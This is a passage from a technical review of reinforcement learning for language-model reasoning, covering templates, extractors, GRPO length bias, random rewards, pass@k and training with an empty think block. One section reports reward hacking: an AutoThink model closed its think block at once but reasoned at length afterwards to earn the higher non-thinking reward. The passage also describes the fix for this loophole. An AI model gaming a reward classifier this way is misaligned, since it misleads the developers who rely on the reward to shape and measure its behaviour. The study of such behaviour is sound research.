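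This result doesn't apply to all RLVR gains. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models boxed nearly all their answers, so extractors that read only boxed answers created almost no extra gain. For a 32B model trained with DAPO, the format share outside mathematics was about 2%, with a wide margin of error. The 82% also depends on Lyu's prompts and choice of extractors, and it isn't an estimate for the figures the models' developers published.

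The extractor and the template therefore need separate checks. Rescoring stored responses finds answers that the first extractor missed, but revealing answers that a bad template kept the model from giving requires new responses with a different template.

### Penalizing answers without a box

The fit between model and format also affects the training signal. Zeng and colleagues compared two rewards on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second did the same, but gave −1 to any response that did not put its answer in a box. It did not require think tags.

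With the penalty, Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the penalty discourages useful exploration, and used only the correctness reward in their main runs.

This can happen to a model like Llama because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the model writes eight responses, the number Zeng and colleagues used. Three are correct but unboxed, four are wrong and unboxed, and one is wrong but boxed. With the penalty, the boxed response gets a reward of 0 and all the others get −1. The boxed response then has an advantage of +2.65, while each correct response has −0.38, so training favors the only boxed response and works against every correct one. If the checker can read unboxed answers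 and rewards only correctness, each correct response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77.

This explanation fits Qwen less well, because Qwen rarely broke the rule at first. The penalty may have pushed Qwen towards shorter reasoning, since a response cut off at the length limit never reaches its box and scores −1, worse than a finished wrong answer. The comparison covers only two models, and Tang and colleagues' much larger model did better with a strict ending. The penalty's effect may therefore depend on how many otherwise good responses break the rule.

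### Gains from a single question

If much of a gain comes from better use of abilities the model already has, very little training data might be enough to produce it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* by filling every batch with copies of one question. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best of these runs raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 questions gave the same score.

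One of the effective questions asks for a wind speed, and the base model could already do most of the steps. The reference answer was 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7. The base model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. With 1,024 responses per training step, that 6.3% was enough for the reward to distinguish between the two answers.

Training on this question could have taught the model habits that help on all the questions, such as boxing the answer, but it can't have taught the mathematics of MATH500. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some questions to correcting such habits, and they believe the same is true of training on the full set. They also measured their starting score with a Qwen prompt. Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same base model without a template, so if the two evaluations are comparable, about 26 of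 the 38 points gained could be performance that the prompt had suppressed.

Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model solely to make its choice of tokens less predictable. After 20 steps its MATH500 score had risen to 63.4%, though longer training reduced the output to random text. The gain was close to that from a format reward, and they suspected that both came from fixing the format. Training on one question with a correctness reward added another 10 points.

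Models that already followed instructions gained less. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's average on six benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 37.1% after training on one question and to 38.2% after training on the full set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% and 19.8%, respectively. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its results on the test benchmarks, which makes all of these gains look somewhat larger than they would on new questions.

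### Random rewards and rewards for format

In 2025, Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Lyu reports a gain of 13.8 points from a reward for merely producing a box. In these figures, random rewards raised accuracy more than the format reward did, so learning to use the box can't be the whole reason random rewards worked.

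The effect of random rewards depends strongly on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. Researchers have offered three explanations for the Qwen result.

The first involves the clipping in GRPO. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping range is 20% in each direction. The probability can rise only to 1, an increase of 11%, so clipping never blocks updates that raise it, but it does block updates that would lower it further once it falls below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore favor what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this could include reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

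Others attribute the gains to memorized test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark without this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this explanation and investigates how training with spurious rewards could switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to recall.

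*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its results, because its training datasets aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses only the training questions, and a model may still have memorized the test questions. The third explanation in the review is that clipping has too small an effect to matter and the outcome depends on how strong the model already is. It is based on gains in some models outside the Qwen family. The dispute remains open because the studies used different prompts and clipping settings.

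Memorization also complicates the comparison of templates. A bare question most closely matches a memorized page, so part of Qwen's high score without a template may come from recall. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the role of the prompt by training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. In one condition, the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the model saw only the random tokens. Final accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, the difference had to come from the instruction and the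 behavior it drew from the model.

Format learning also seems to come early. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a reward for format alone matched a correctness reward for about the first 15 steps and accounted for roughly 85% of the improvement in that phase. After that, the format-only run barely improved, even after 100 steps, while the correctness reward kept raising accuracy. In the pilot by Liu and colleagues, a 3B model on an arithmetic puzzle received a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. The format reward dominated the first 88 steps, and the model began to optimize for correct answers only after that.

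A short training run can therefore mislead us about what the reward teaches. If accuracy is still in its first steep rise, a useful comparison is a run of the same length that rewards only format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) made such a comparison for a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own answers, and the method generally beat the format reward across datasets and model sizes. Some gains can therefore go beyond format even when the reward contains no information about correctness.

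### Settling on one format from pretraining

Reinforcement learning may leave a base model with only one of the several ways of writing solutions it has seen. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied this with models of 150 million parameters, small enough for the researchers to control all the pretraining data. They mixed two sets of mathematical solutions, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, which have easily distinguished styles.

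One model first wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Within the first pass through the training questions, it had switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, reached a lower accuracy and got worse near the end of training. So training did not always settle on the most common format or the best one.

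*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible reason in another controlled setting. Its models had learned two patterns of reasoning, each suited to one of two kinds of problem. After reinforcement learning, the models were almost perfectly accurate, and the share of responses using the forward pattern closely matched the share of problems suited to it, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. The models had learned to use the better pattern for each problem. When most questions suit one pattern, the same process looks like a general increase in that pattern.

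These results mean that the template and the questions together affect which existing response style becomes dominant. A developer can track this by sorting a sample of responses by style at several points in training. If one style becomes dominant while accuracy levels off, a different template or a broader set of questions may bring back a better style.

### Does training go beyond the base model?

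Recovery and format explain much of the gain on some models, but they don't settle whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two questions, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both questions, while the trained model can solve only one.

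Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Many of the trained models they tested came from SimpleRL-Zoo. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

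With so many attempts, a model might get a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses to GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such questions and gave at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and gave sound reasoning for 23. The programming results are harder to dismiss as luck, because a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

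Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using Mistral-Small-24B. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 128. They took this as evidence that training had improved the model's reasoning rather than just reordering its answers. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models from the project but not this one, so both results could be right for the models tested. The lead might also disappear beyond 128 attempts.

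The template could account for part of the disagreement, because a bad one can make a base model look incapable of hard problems even with many attempts. Suppose a base model finds the right answer to a hard question in 1% of its attempts, but with a badly matched template only a tenth of those answers are formatted correctly for the grader. Its pass@128 falls from 72% to 12%. On an easier question that it solves half the time, the same template lowers pass@128 by only about 0.1 points.

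Yue and colleagues gave base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples, and noticed that the base models often produced badly formatted responses. This put the base models at a disadvantage, so the finding that they overtook the trained ones is more convincing. For Mistral, the same disadvantage could explain some of the gap. Measuring the base model's pass@128 with several templates would show how much.

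There is stronger evidence for the limited claim that a correctness reward keeps improving accuracy after a format reward has stopped doing so. The correctness reward added about 7 points to the 1.5B model's best score without a template. Much of this gain may come from making rare successes frequent, which helps a user who asks only once. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as one measure of the solutions available to a base model, but does not equate the two. A question that a model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so failure at large k doesn't prove that the model has no path to the answer.

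If a base model fails a whole class of problems under every template, even with many attempts, a new template is unlikely to help. Distillation from a stronger model might help, since Yue and colleagues found that it raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested. More pretraining on relevant text is another option, as it was for Llama-3.2-3B.

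## Reading the growth of response length

During R1-Zero's training, average response length on the training questions rose along with accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets this growth as the model learning, without any outside change, to solve problems with "more thinking time". As training went on, responses contained more checking and more alternative approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common.

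Average response length counts every token, whatever it contributes. It can rise because the model writes more steps that help it, but also because of text after the answer, repetition that runs up to the token limit, a higher limit, or the way the training loss weights long responses. Several of these can contribute in the same run. DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so a change to the training setup contributed to the last part of the curve.

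### Extra steps that help

Some added length is useful. Zeng and colleagues compared responses from Mistral-Small-24B before and after training. In one example, the trained model substituted its first solution into the original expression, found that it failed, tried another possibility and reached the right answer. The base model did not check its solution this way.

Tang and colleagues give a rough measure of how much accuracy improves with response length. In the last stage of training, they taught their trillion-parameter model three modes, each with its own system prompt and token limit. The table shows each mode's average tokens per response and accuracy on two mathematics contests.

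| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Medium mode used 3.4 times as many tokens as low mode and scored about 22 points higher on both contests. High mode used 2.6 times as many tokens as medium mode but scored only 0.6 points higher on AIME and 4.3 points higher on HMMT, where scores were lower to begin with. Some low-mode responses may have failed because they reached the length limit, so the table measures the combined effect of each mode's prompt, limit and training.

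A developer also can't infer a gain in accuracy from a count of reflective phrases. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same mathematics questions, but that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Harder questions may prompt more reflection, so this comparison can't show that reflecting is useless.

### Repetition and the token limit

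Text after the answer can lengthen responses without helping, as in the garbled endings that Tang and colleagues stopped with a stricter format. A model can also repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. To track this, Zeng and colleagues measured the share of responses that reached the limit and the average length of those that ended on their own. For most of their models, the share stayed below 5% while finished responses grew longer. For Mistral-7B, the share was high and the length of finished responses fluctuated widely. The researchers read its output and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

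The average hides this difference. If a share c of responses reaches the limit L, and the rest have an average length F, then

average length = c × L + (1 − c) × F

With a limit of 8,000 tokens and finished responses of 1,000, the average length rises from 1,140 tokens to 2,400 when the share of responses that reach the limit rises from 2% to 20%, even though finished responses haven't become longer.

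A higher token limit can lengthen responses even when the model doesn't repeat itself. A response cut off before its answer earns no accuracy reward, so the limit penalizes long working, and raising it removes part of that penalty. Tang and colleagues compared runs with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on their 104-billion-parameter model. The higher limit made responses nearly twice as long but raised the reward only slightly. Responses grew longer on all kinds of problems, not only difficult ones.

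R1-Zero gained more from its jump in response length at step 8,200, since accuracy rose too. One plausible reason is that some responses had been hitting the length limit before they reached an answer. Comparing the share of responses cut off before and after the limit changed would test this. In the first stage of their main run, Tang and colleagues doubled the limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the growth in response length during that stage also reflects the higher limit.

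### The length bias in GRPO

The loss function can change length even when the limit stays fixed. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyzed, the software adds up the training signal over the tokens of a response and divides by the number of tokens. If response i has advantage A_i and length |o_i|, each of its tokens gets the weight

w_i = A_i / |o_i|

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore has a weight of −0.005 per token if it is 200 tokens long and −0.0005 if it is 2,000 tokens long. The next table compares these weights with those from a loss that sums the token losses without dividing by length.

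| Response | Per token, divided by length | Whole response, divided | Per token, summed | Whole response, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.005 | +1 | +1 | +200 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +0.0005 | +1 | +1 | +2,000 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.005 | −1 | −1 | −200 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −1 | −1 | −2,000 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. With division, training penalizes each token of a long wrong response a tenth as much as each token of a short one, which favors longer wrong responses. Among correct responses, it favors short ones, because each token gets ten times as much reinforcement as in a long one.

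The effect is clearest at a point where the outcome no longer depends on what the model writes next. Suppose a response has gone so wrong that it can't recover. The model stops at 200 tokens with probability q, or else continues to 2,000. Averaged over many samples, the update changes its preference for stopping in proportion to

q(1 − q) × (w_stop − w_continue)

With division, the difference in brackets is −0.005 − (−0.0005) = −0.0045, so the model becomes less likely to stop. If the response has already reached the right answer and continuing cannot make it wrong, the signs reverse and the model becomes more likely to stop. When every token has the same weight, the difference is zero in both cases, so training favors neither length.

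Dividing by response length lengthens responses that are bound to fail and shortens successful ones. Its effect on average length depends on how long each kind is and how early in the response its outcome is settled.

The same bias exists outside GRPO. The PPO formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length and it makes no difference.

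PPO can also restrain length through its penalty for drifting from the reference model. It usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger penalty. If the penalty averages 0.00005 per token, a response of 200 tokens loses 0.01 points of reward and one of 10,000 tokens loses 0.5. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this difference as a possible reason why PPO could keep responses from growing.

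### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of the response's own length, so the advantage has the same weight for each token however long the response is. It also omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly.

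Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using the R1 template, competition problems from MATH and a reward for correctness alone. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the five test benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was maintained.

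Responses grew longer under both versions, which suggests that the bias was only part of the cause. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation too. That second change reduces the weight of very hard questions, which could affect length if those questions draw the longest responses. Still, wrong responses were longer under GRPO, as expected from the length bias.

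Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Llama model after more pretraining on mathematics. GRPO increased accuracy and response length together, which could look like long reasoning emerging. Dr. GRPO greatly reduced the growth in length.

It's unclear how much of R1-Zero's curve came from this bias. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of a whole response and doesn't divide by length, but the code may differ from the formula, as it did in the PPO implementations. The SimpleRL-Zoo runs show that responses can grow without the full bias. Zeng and colleagues divided by the total number of tokens in all eight responses to a question, so every token in a group had the same divisor, and responses still grew longer in nine of their ten models. A longer response still gets a slightly smaller penalty because it increases that total. If the other seven responses have 600 tokens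 each, a token in a 200-token response has only 1.4 times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token response, compared with ten times when each response is divided by its own length.

### Why Ring-Zero sums over tokens

In Liu and colleagues' study, removing the division by length from the loss held response length down. The results of Tang and colleagues seem to contradict this. On their 104-billion-parameter model, responses grew much longer with a loss summed over tokens and stayed flat with one divided by length. Tang and colleagues used the sum in the first stage of training to encourage longer responses, and later restored the division to contain the growth.

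| Loss | Weight per token | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-level | Advantage ÷ the response's own length | GRPO as analyzed by Liu and colleagues; second and third stages of Tang and colleagues |
| Token-level, sum or fixed divisor | Advantage, or advantage ÷ a constant | Dr. GRPO; first stage of Tang and colleagues |
| Token-level, shared divisor | Advantage ÷ total tokens in the group | Zeng and colleagues |

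With a sum over tokens, long responses become more common when they are right more often, rather than simply for being long. Long responses are likely to be right more often early in training if the base model usually gives a short answer with little working. Suppose the model solves an easy question in 200 tokens and a hard one in 2,000, with the same advantage. Dividing by response length gives each token of the long solution a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one, so the steps that solved the hard question get little reinforcement. With the sum, those steps get full weight. Tang and colleagues used the sum at the stage when they wanted such steps to become more common.

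The sum also includes no incentive to be brief. If another check occasionally corrects an answer and is never penalized, training keeps favoring more checks. By the second stage, the model already wrote long solutions, and division then favored the shorter correct ones.

Tang and colleagues' flat curve is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' main finding, since average length can stay level while right responses get shorter and wrong ones get longer. But Liu and colleagues saw overall length rise with division, and Tang and colleagues did not. Their models differed in size by a factor of about seventy, and they used different questions and clipping methods. Comparing the two losses on the same model, with lengths reported separately for right and wrong responses, would show whether these differences explain the results.

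### Longer answers to problems already solved

Tang and colleagues tracked the questions that their model answered correctly on the first attempt, and found that its responses to them kept growing as training continued. They call this "length inertia". It suggests that added length does not only reflect useful work, since the model could already solve these problems with shorter responses.

They explain this growth as a shortcut, with the model writing more tokens because that is a safer way to collect reward. But a longer response earns no extra reward, and a question whose responses are all correct has no direct effect on the update. The growth on such questions must come from updates on other questions. A plausible explanation is that the model learns a general habit of writing more on hard questions, where this helps, and applies it to easy ones too.

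*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, though it still reasons too much on some simple questions. This is consistent with length inertia, because a model can use fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones throughout training while its responses to both get longer.

Some of the added text was not needed for the accuracy the model reached. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct response to each question, had the model cut the parts it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions. The new model wrote much more concisely and scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, compared with 84.2% for the model that had written the solutions. Some of the gain may have come from training only on correct solutions.

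### Length and verification don't always rise together

To examine what models were doing in their longer responses, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response to a set of olympiad problems for four behaviors: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals, and enumeration (working through the possible cases). They preferred this to counting words such as "wait" because they found that such words are only weakly related to actual checking.

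The results differed by model. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost none of the responses to about half. In DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, verification and enumeration also increased greatly as their finished responses grew longer. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 training iterations, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 11.3% to 29.2% over the full run.

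In the small Qwen2.5 models (0.5B and 1.5B parameters), the main change was that subgoal setting became four to five times as common. The 7B and 32B Qwen models already showed all these behaviors often before training, and the shares barely changed, although responses got somewhat longer and accuracy improved. A developer who saw only the length curve for one of these models could wrongly conclude that training had taught it to check its work. Mistral-7B rarely showed any of the behaviors throughout, which fits the incoherent text in its long responses.

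These counts depend on how one model classified the purpose of each passage. They record how many responses contain a behavior at least once, so a response with ten checks counts the same as a response with one. The share of responses containing checks could therefore stay level even if a model were adding more checks to each response.

Response length also depends on the difficulty of the training questions. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their easiest set, its responses got shorter. On their hardest set, Mistral-7B's responses got much longer but its accuracy did not improve, because it rarely earned any reward. The starting model also affects length. Mistral-Small-24B reached a lower maximum length and accuracy when the researchers first fine-tuned it on short worked solutions.

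### Rewards that shorten reasoning

Some rewards for the right answer make the reasoning shorter. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two 3B models that already followed instructions, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. The model writes its reasoning z after a prompt p, and the software then computes how likely the model would be to write the reference answer a* next. One of the rewards is the logarithm of that probability:

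R = log π(a* | p, z)

Here π is the probability the model assigns. This reward doesn't need a program that checks answers, so it also works for proofs and other long texts. The table gives the average length of the reasoning in tokens, including the formatting. MATH and DeepScaleR have short answers that a program can check, while NuminaProof has long proofs. No run used a correctness reward on the proofs.

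| Model and questions | Before training | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 321 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 452 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 295 | 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 454 | 533 |
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | – | 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | – | 5 |

The correctness reward raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 17.1% to 42.7% with no growth in response length. On DeepScaleR, its accuracy rose from 10.1% to 28.6% while its reasoning got shorter. Accuracy can therefore rise a great deal without longer responses, though some of these gains may come from learning the answer format.

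With the log-probability reward, reasoning got shorter early in training on all four datasets. Its length recovered on questions with short answers, but on long-form questions it shrank to almost nothing and stayed there. Qwen's average of 5 tokens on the proofs means almost no reasoning was left, since a model fine-tuned to answer directly also used five tokens, all of them formatting. The trained models then predicted the reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned without reasoning.

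Kwiatkowski and colleagues tentatively attribute the early drop in length to the log-probability reward. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability of the right answer, so the reward favored brevity from the start. When the reward was the probability itself, they found no such relation, and responses to the checkable questions did not get shorter early in training. The logarithm matters because it magnifies differences between small probabilities. If shorter reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, the plain reward rises by about 0.01, but its logarithm rises by 4.6.

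This explains the drop better than it explains the failure to recover on long answers. The researchers suggest that useful long reasoning may take longer to learn, or that a model writing a long proof may do the necessary computation as it writes the proof. They are not convinced by either explanation. If the model only needed more time, preventing the early drop should have helped. But a penalty for very short reasoning, or a stronger pull towards the starting model, kept the reasoning long and made performance worse. They note that a related method, JEPO, eventually beat direct fine-tuning on long answers in a much longer run with larger batches, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

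### What the template contributes

The template affects response length before training starts. A model told to write out its reasoning is more likely to do so than one asked only for the answer, although it can still leave the think block empty.

The template's effect on length growth during training is harder to determine because none of the following experiments isolates it. Liu and colleagues trained one model with three different templates, but reported accuracy for those runs, not length. Their comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used the R1 template for both, so the template can't explain the difference between them. Zeng and colleagues gave simpler prompts to weaker models, so the prompt and the model changed together. Tang and colleagues used three modes, each with its own prompt and token limit.

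A direct test would train the same base model on the same questions, with the same loss and token limit, under three prompts: the R1 template, the same instructions without tags, and the bare question. The checker should accept answers in the same parts of the response for all three, because the reward can also change response length. For example, the penalty for unboxed answers made Llama's responses longer and eventually made Qwen's shorter. The developer should also record length before the first update, to separate the template's effect on starting length from its effect on growth.

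### What to log

Every log should include the share of responses cut off at the token limit and the average length of those that finished, the two numbers that Zeng and colleagues used. The developer should also record the token limit at each step, since a change in the limit can be mistaken for a change in the model.

Length should be reported separately for right and wrong responses, because the overall average also depends on how many of each there are. Suppose right responses average 800 tokens and wrong ones 2,000. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the overall average falls from 1,760 to 1,280 even though neither group's average has changed. Rising accuracy can also hide growth in both groups. Wrong responses come more often from hard questions, so the fairest comparison is between right and wrong responses to the same question. Using a fixed set of test questions, including some that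 the model could solve from the start, prevents changes in the training questions from affecting the length curve.

The tags allow tokens inside and outside the think block to be counted separately. If the template supplies the opening tag, the count for the block starts at the first token of the response. Responses that never close the block should have their own category, because otherwise all their repetition counts as reasoning. The count outside the block includes text after the answer and any working that has moved into the answer, which can happen when a model in NO-THINK mode writes longer responses. Neither count measures how much a reader can learn from the reasoning.

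| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| More responses reach the limit, but finished ones stay the same length | Repetition or failure to stop | Read the responses that were cut off |
| Length rises after the closing think tag | Text after the answer, or working moved out of the block | Find the position of the first complete answer |
| Wrong responses grow and right ones don't | Division by response length | Repeat a short run with a constant divisor |
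| Length jumps when the limit changes | Larger token budget | Test the models from before and after the change at both limits |
| Length grows on questions the model already solved | A general habit of writing more | Fine-tune on shortened solutions and compare accuracy |
| Right responses to hard questions grow as accuracy rises | Possibly useful extra steps | Remove or shorten the steps and see whether the answers change |

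## Training with the think block left empty

Some developers run reinforcement learning in NO-THINK mode, where the template supplies a think block that is already closed and empty. They want better answers without long reasoning. However, accuracy can rise because the model writes its reasoning after the block instead, and recent experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from this.

### How the template switches modes

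Qwen3 uses the same weights for both modes. In THINK mode, the prompt ends where the assistant's turn begins. If a developer sets `enable_thinking` to False, the template adds four tokens to the prompt: the opening tag, a blank line, the closing tag and another blank line.

These tokens work as a switch because Qwen trained the model to treat them as one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage in which Qwen fine-tuned its largest models on responses with and without reasoning. The responses without reasoning kept an empty think block, so both kinds had the same layout. The smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes from the largest ones through fine-tuning and distillation, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026).

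An empty block makes a direct answer more likely, but it doesn't restrict what the model writes next. The answer to a mathematics problem is usually a worked solution, and its steps can help the model just as they would inside the block. Models without a THINK mode can also write at length. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no THINK mode, wrote more than 9,000 tokens per response on AIME 2024. Adding Qwen's flag for NO-THINK mode to the prompt only reduced this to about 8,000.

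### Reasoning models without their think block

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that had learned to always reason in a think block. They filled the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and closed it, so it was not strictly empty. The model then went straight to a step-by-step solution.

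On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did as well without its normal reasoning as with it, and used less than a third of the tokens. On five mathematics and programming benchmarks, it did worse with a single attempt but caught up as the number of attempts increased.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods under equal token limits, forcing a final answer when a response reached its limit. With 700 tokens per response on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% without its normal reasoning and 28.9% with it. A 700-token limit often cuts off long reasoning before it reaches a solution, so this result is weak evidence about whether long reasoning helps when there is room for it. At about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning again scored higher on single attempts.

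The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was an exception. Closing the block barely reduced the number of tokens there, as we would expect if the model did much of the same work in its answer.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, examined such answers in six models. With thinking switched off, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses to open-ended questions still contained at least one explicit inference step. Such steps were less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. A strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended responses that did so from almost none to about 40%, averaged over five models. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so at least some of the steps were probably useful.

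### Rewarding a model for not thinking

A developer can train the model to choose whether to think, instead of fixing the mode in the template. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that skipping the think block can be better on simple problems, and used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip it. *When2Think* (2026) gives half of the training responses an empty block and half a normal one, then lets the trained model decide which to use.

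Many of these methods give a correct answer a higher reward if the model skipped the think block. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, explain how a model can collect this higher reward while still reasoning at length in the answer. The software typically classifies a response by its first token, so a response that starts with the closing think tag counts as non-thinking, whatever comes after it.

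In the first training stage of a method called AutoThink, the model sometimes left the think block empty but still reasoned at length after it. On AIME 2024, its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses. In one example, the model closed the block immediately, wrote out a long search for the answer with phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then wrote the closing tag a second time.

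Gan and colleagues prevent this with a separate length limit for each question. The limit is twice the average number of tokens after the closing tag in responses where the model used the block. If those solutions average 400 tokens, a non-thinking response can have up to 800. A correct non-thinking response within the limit earns 2 points, while a correct thinking response earns 1. A wrong non-thinking response within the limit earns −1, and a non-thinking response over the limit earns −2, even if it is correct.

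With this reward, non-thinking responses on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens, and overall accuracy rose from the starting model's 28.6% to 37.7%. But the model used the non-thinking mode for only 1.7% of its responses on that test. On hard problems, it mainly learned to use the think block, and most of the accuracy came from responses that used it. On an easier set of olympiad problems, it skipped the block about a fifth of the time.

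### Qwen3 trained only in NO-THINK mode

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with GRPO on mathematics questions, always with the empty think block in the prompt. The models could not choose between thinking and non-thinking modes. The reward depended only on the final answer, with no bonus for brevity.

The models were tested in the same mode on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two responses per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Training rewarded an answer on a line beginning with "Answer:", while the test checked for a boxed answer, so learning the rewarded layout probably explains little of the gain.

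Its responses also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The bias from dividing by each response's length can't explain this, because Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens. They suspected "thinking leakage", meaning that the model was drawing on the reasoning it already did in THINK mode, and measured its similarity to THINK mode in three ways.

The simplest measure counts reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The next uses the original model as a fixed judge. For each token of a response, the software computes how probable the original model finds it after an open think block and after an empty one:

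score(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ_t [log π_0(y_t | p_T, y_<t) − log π_0(y_t | p_N, y_<t)]

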